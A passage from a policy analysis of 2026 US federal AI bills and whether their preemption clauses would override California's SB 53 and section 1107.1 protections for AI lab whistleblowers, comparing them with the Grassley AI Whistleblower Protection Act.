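Bullock worries most about laws that states have not passed yet. He regards SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois as a foundation for stronger laws, which he expects states to pass between 2027 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny. The Great American AI Act would block those laws too. He would consider the Act's preemption clause "a very reasonable compromise" if it clearly removed only the state frontier laws that the federal duties replace, and he thinks most of the AI safety community would then drop its opposition.

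The response to the FRONTIER Act partly supports him. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on independent auditing of AI companies, had concerns about the June draft but welcomed the "narrower preemption" of its successor in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Safety advocates are divided over how much preemption to accept. The argument that preemption itself harms whistleblowers comes mainly from whistleblower organisations and the former OpenAI employees who signed their letter.

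### Violations that employees could still report

The 2026 bills would do the least harm to employees who report that a lab broke its safety promises. Under either bill, large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, much as SB 53 requires now. Bullock notes that the June draft copies some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word. A lab that skipped the tests in its plan would break federal law instead of California law. Bullock points out that state whistleblower laws, including California's, already protect employees who report federal violations.

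Those general laws appear safe from preemption. The June draft exempts generally applicable laws, and *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists labor and workplace protections and common-law remedies among them. The FRONTIER Act preserves general laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers". Section 1102.5 is such a law, so it should remain in force under both. This also weakens ARI's complaint, at least in California, where an employee who reported a breach of the federal regime to a government agency could rely on state law.

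Employees might even have more violations to report under a federal law. SB 53 mostly requires developers to report incidents that have already hurt someone. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model as critical safety incidents, whether or not anyone is harmed. A lab that hid such an incident would be breaking the law, and an employee could report it to the authorities.

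However, there could be a gap before the new duties begin. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their plans, but the preemption clause has no delayed start. If it took effect immediately, California could not enforce SB 53's equivalent duty during that year. An employee who saw a lab abandon its safety plan in that period might have no violation to report.

The sponsors evidently meant the clause to apply to SB 53, although a lawyer for California could argue that it bars only "new" obligations and that SB 53's are older than the bill. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 among the statutes they targeted with the clause.

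The coalition's argument is stronger for state rules that have no federal replacement. Trahan's office wrote that the June draft would preempt AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. A federal agency would write voluntary standards in place of the watermarking rule. Ignoring a voluntary standard is usually legal, so employees would have no breach to report.

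Bullock expects the draft to also override parts of a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps state laws on chatbots and children, if companies could realistically comply only by training their models differently. Other laws would still make some of this conduct illegal. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of the problem because it preempts state duties in only three areas and expressly preserves laws that protect minors from AI systems.

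Either bill would also limit what California could add. The June draft defines "development" as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including evaluating it, so for three years California probably could not extend SB 53 as OpenAI requested after the Hugging Face hack. The FRONTIER Act would also block a new state reporting duty, though its own definition of an incident might cover a similar hack.

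### Would section 1107.1 survive?

The third part of the coalition's argument, about dangers that break no law, is the hardest to assess. Section 1107.1 is a labor law, which suggests that it would survive preemption, but it applies only to frontier developers, so it would be hard to fit under an exemption for general laws. Its survival would then depend on whether the preemption clauses cover it at all.

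No existing federal preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts have no direct precedent for the June draft. Bullock considers the phrase narrower than "relating to", which would cover any state law with a connection to the subject, but broader than "expressly regulates", which covers only state laws whose text names the forbidden subject. Congress used "expressly regulates" in its law on spam email.

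He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. The Supreme Court did this in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, when it held that federal law overrode a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Under this approach, the June draft would override a state law that in practice mainly regulates AI development, or that a company can realistically obey only by changing how it develops models.

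Bullock does not apply the test to section 1107.1, but the section seems to pass it. A lab can comply without changing how it trains or tests its models, as long as it does not retaliate against an employee who reports a danger. A company would answer that the section exists to change how labs handle dangerous models, and that it is part of a statute the sponsors wanted to move to the federal level.

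Trahan's office has given that answer some support. It wrote that the draft would "federalize" SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, and it included whistleblower protection among the standards that "belong" at the federal level. But "federalize" has no settled legal meaning, and the office listed these three laws separately from those the draft would "preempt". *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, warns that the clause could preempt all three laws, whereas the Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override state frontier laws.

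The FRONTIER Act threatens section 1107.1 less, even though it contains no whistleblower protection. It defines transparency and incident reporting as disclosure or reporting "by a developer". An employee who warns the attorney general is not the developer, and a ban on firing that employee does not require the company to disclose anything. Trahan's office wrote that the clause matches preemption to the functions the bill takes over, and protecting employees is not one of them.

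A company could still argue that section 1107.1 imposes an obligation "with respect to" risk transparency, and point out that the sponsors named all of SB 53 as a target. SB 53's internal reporting channel is more vulnerable to preemption because a large developer must give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The federal bill defines transparency to include telling any "other person" about the practices a developer uses to manage catastrophic risks, and a court could decide that this covers the updates.

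An employee would have to decide whether to speak before a court had settled these questions. The first ruling might well come after a lab had fired someone, who then sued and faced preemption as a defence. If the lab won, an employee who warned of a lawful danger would have no other protection and would be in the same position as the "Right to Warn" signers in 2024, because section 1102.5 covers only violations and, as Bullock notes, so does the whistleblower section of the June draft.

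A sentence preserving state laws against retaliation would remove most of the doubt. Trahan's floor preemption might have the same effect, since section 1107.1 protects people the July bill does not. Somebody would still have to decide which state laws count as "more protective", which Broadband Breakfast lists as an open question for the next Congress.

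## Could a federal whistleblower law replace California's?

A federal law could replace most of section 1107.1. Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect many warnings that SB 53 does not, and it would not override any state law. The House proposals that would override state AI laws would give whistleblowers much less protection, and the latest would give them none.

### The case for one national rule

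SB 53 is a state law that applies to a handful of companies. An engineer at a lab's office in another state may not be able to rely on it, and someone who finds a danger at a company that trains no frontier models can't. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan used this kind of gap to argue for the Great American AI Act. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would turn the leading state laws against retaliation into "nationwide standards".

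The federal draft would protect many more people than California's law. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, a briefing from an employment law firm, notes that the draft's whistleblower section covers workers at any employer, not just the large AI developers. The gain would be smaller at the frontier labs, because most of their relevant employees live in California, according to Bullock.

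Federal agencies might also be better able to act on a warning than California's attorney general, whose office would need specialist help to judge it. Bullock argues that the federal government has far more regulatory expertise than any state, and that only it can realistically handle the most serious national security risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, now receives $15 million, and the June draft would authorise $100 million a year for it.

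Companies have their own reasons for wanting a single standard. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the United States to fall behind China, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The complaint has some merit when it comes to paperwork. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

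The argument that differing state laws burden companies is much weaker for whistleblower protection. A company can obey every state's retaliation law at once by not punishing anyone who reports a danger. Different rules on internal reporting channels would still cost money, but probably not much for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

The sponsors also promised a standard backed by both federal and state enforcement. In the draft, state attorneys general would help enforce the transparency and auditing rules but not the whistleblower section. An employee who suffered retaliation would have to complain to the federal Department of Labor and could later sue.

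### What the Grassley bill would protect

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Chris Coons of Delaware, one of the Democrats, said he had long worried that technology companies know much more about the risks of their products than regulators, researchers and the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). Obernolte himself sponsors the House version, as DLA Piper notes.

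The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees, and current and former independent contractors, of any business that pays them for their work. They may report:

- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
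- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

Under the Grassley bill, a worker needs only a reasonable belief that one of these has occurred. The provision on security lapses covers the kind of weakness at OpenAI that Saunders described to the Senate. An employee could report one without identifying a broken law or estimating how many people a thief might harm.

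Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis from AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, that the phrase "substantial and specific danger", borrowed from the law for federal employees, has three decades of case law behind it. They add that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. California business groups called a "substantial danger" too subjective a test for SB 53. The case law partly answers that objection, since courts would not have to invent the test's meaning, but the test would still be hard to apply to a model whose abilities experts dispute.

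The federal bill would let workers take these reports to the attorney general, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also go to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. SB 53 leaves unclear whether reports to Congress are covered, which the federal bill settles by naming Congress explicitly. CAISI might not qualify under the federal bill, because it currently sits inside a non-regulatory agency. It fits more comfortably under SB 53, which lets covered employees report to any "federal authority". Neither measure protects someone who goes to a journalist.

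The federal remedies are stronger than California's in most respects. A worker who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay owed with interest, and compensatory damages that include legal costs. To win, a worker would only have to show that the report contributed to the punishment, as under SB 53. The worker would first have to complain to the Department of Labor, but could take the case to a jury in federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days.

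No contract could waive these rights, and no employer could force a worker into arbitration before they sought relief. SB 53 permits arbitration agreements. Gitau and colleagues still see a gap, because the federal bill stops a company from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement against a protected report but does not forbid the company to discourage reports. An employee who believes an intimidating contract may never learn that a court would refuse to enforce it. California's law is better on this point because Section 1107.1, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, forbids a frontier developer even to "make" or "adopt" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report.

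A more serious weakness is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which Gitau and colleagues say appears in no other federal whistleblower law. They fear that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, while an employer could cite any response, "however cosmetic", as a defence. The reasonable-belief standard should reduce this problem, since an employee could be wrong about the company's response and still be protected. But nobody knows what a court would consider an appropriate response, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase.

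In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also credited the amendment with extending protection to contractors, although the 2025 bill already covered them. The amendment was still pending when they wrote in August, and it is unclear what happened to it afterward.

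### Why the House draft protects fewer warnings

DLA Piper lists the House version of the Grassley bill among the measures that the Great American AI Act incorporates. The Act keeps much of that bill's language, including the coverage of contractors, the double back pay and the ban on waivers. But the U.S. House's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) narrows the definition of an "AI violation" to a violation of federal law, or of related rules, that concerns AI. It drops the provisions on dangers and security lapses.

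Bullock calls this a serious defect and the Grassley bill the "gold standard". He argues that a federal right to report violations adds little for employees who already have one under state law. That is true of most lab employees in California. Contractors would gain more, since section 1102.5 protects only employees, and so would anyone whose employer relies on forced arbitration.

One phrase in the draft might protect some warnings about dangers that break no law. Besides reports of AI violations, the draft protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees, one of which includes the substantial and specific danger test. A lab engineer could argue that Congress had extended the test to private companies by including this phrase. The company would answer that those paragraphs concern government workers, and could cite the summary by the Office of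 Congresswoman Lori Trahan, which describes the section as protecting people who report "a violation of federal AI law". The engineer might reply that the phrase would then have little effect in a section about private employers. The engineer's argument is reasonable, but relying on it would put their career at risk.

The claim that the draft would make state whistleblower laws national is therefore only partly right. The draft would protect workers in every state from retaliation for reporting federal violations, with better remedies than many have now. But it would leave out section 1107.1's protection for warnings about dangers that break no law. FPF notes that the draft also omits the California and Illinois requirements to tell employees about their rights and give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

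The draft's transparency and auditing duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, while the whistleblower section has no expiry date. Employees could therefore keep the right to report federal violations after many of the relevant AI rules had lapsed. Preemption would end at the same time, though, so California could enforce its own rules again.

Bullock wrote that Trahan's office had signalled it might strengthen the whistleblower section in a later draft. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, has no such section. The sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), lists audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks but does not mention whistleblowers. The sponsors say they developed the bill as part of the wider June framework, so they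 could still pursue whistleblower protections separately. It is unclear whether the bill Anthropic circulated in Congress protects whistleblowers.

### One warning under four laws

Suppose a frontier developer in California has a model that could attack a hospital network without human supervision. A safety evaluator on its staff and one of its independent contractors both conclude that one such attack could seriously injure 30 people but would do far less than $1 billion in damage. Managers have seen the results and done nothing. The company has broken no law, and neither worker believes that it has. Both tell the FBI, and the company dismisses them for it.

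Suppose the tests had pointed to 100 serious injuries instead. The table shows who would have protection in each case, assuming a court finds their beliefs reasonable and the danger substantial and specific.

| Law | Evaluator, 30 injuries | Evaluator, 100 injuries | Contractor, 30 or 100 injuries | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 alone | No | No | No | It protects employees who report violations of law |
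| SB 53 | No | Yes | No | The risk must involve more than 50 people, and the law covers only employees with safety responsibilities |
| Grassley bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | It sets no minimum number of victims and covers independent contractors |
| June 2026 House draft | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | It covers independent contractors but clearly protects only reports of federal violations |

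The Grassley bill protects the two workers best here, partly because their managers have ignored the danger. If the workers had called the FBI on the day they got the results, before anyone at the company could react, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond, and both might lose the bill's protection. SB 53 doesn't require a failure to respond, so the evaluator who warned of 100 injuries would still have a claim in California. Employees who think a danger is urgent are the most likely to call early, which is a strong reason to delete this requirement from the Grassley bill.

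The bill would give less protection to evaluators who work for independent organisations that test a lab's models under a partnership, often without payment from the lab. It defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it would apparently stop the testing organisation from firing its own researcher over a report, but would not stop the lab from cutting off the researcher's access or pressing the organisation to remove them. SB 53 has the same gap. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

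### Add federal protection or trade for it?

The coalition led by the National Whistleblower Center supports the Grassley bill, but its December 2025 letter, as published by Transparency International U.S., says federal whistleblower protections "must never be traded for preemption". The signers want the bill to be a "federal floor" that adds to state laws instead of replacing them.

A federal floor works like the federal minimum wage, which every employer must meet but states can exceed. Under a floor, a contractor in California could use the Grassley bill because SB 53 leaves contractors out, and an evaluator could use SB 53 if the company claimed it had not had time to respond. A federal rule that displaces state law would leave both workers with only what Congress had written. As it stands, the Grassley bill would create a floor, because it contains no preemption clause and a company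 can easily obey both it and SB 53. Only a separate preemption clause, such as the one in the June draft, would threaten SB 53.

The coalition's best reply to the case for a national rule is that a right to report is less useful without AI laws to enforce. An official who receives a warning about a dangerous but lawful test may have no power to stop it, and an employee has less reason to risk a career if nothing is likely to happen. State AI laws can give officials some of that power, as could the federal duties in the Obernolte and Trahan bills. But the signers overstate the connection when they suggest the Grassley bill needs state AI laws to fulfil its potential. The bill's definition of "AI violation" includes violations of federal law but not state law, so a report that a lab had broken SB 53 would be protected only if it also involved a danger or security lapse that the bill covers.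 Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add AI-related state laws to the definition.

The strongest objection to the coalition is that the Grassley bill protects more warnings than SB 53 does. Congress could enact the Grassley bill without the troublesome phrase and, in return, preempt only section 1107.1. Covered employees would lose their anonymous internal channel and the ban on contracts that deter reports. But employees outside the safety teams and contractors everywhere would be protected when they warned the government, and nobody would have to guess whether a danger threatened 30 people or 60. Most AI workers would be better off, so it would be hard to argue that refusing every such trade serves their interests.

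Nobody in Congress has publicly offered that trade, though. The June draft would preempt far more than section 1107.1 and would protect whistleblowers less than the Grassley bill. The FRONTIER Act would preempt less but includes no whistleblower protections of its own. The coalition's letter mainly opposed "sweeping preemption of state AI authority", and its position on that is sound. Legislators would probably be making a bad bargain if they freed companies from dozens of state rules in return for a promise not to punish whistleblowers, because that freedom could be worth a great deal to a company, while the promise would burden a law-abiding one very little.

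Another reason to prefer a federal floor, even if Congress offered better terms, is that federal whistleblower laws have often needed repair. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud. But according to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department read it so narrowly that it dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who had written the provision, protested, and Congress extended it to subsidiaries in 2010. The Supreme Court did not confirm until 2014, in *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, that it also covered employees of a listed company's contractors.

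An AI law could go wrong in the same way, most obviously over the meaning of an "appropriate" response or the legal status of outside evaluators. California could correct such a mistake for its own workers if the federal law set only minimum protections, but if that law displaced the state's whistleblower rules, those workers would have to wait for Congress or the courts to act.
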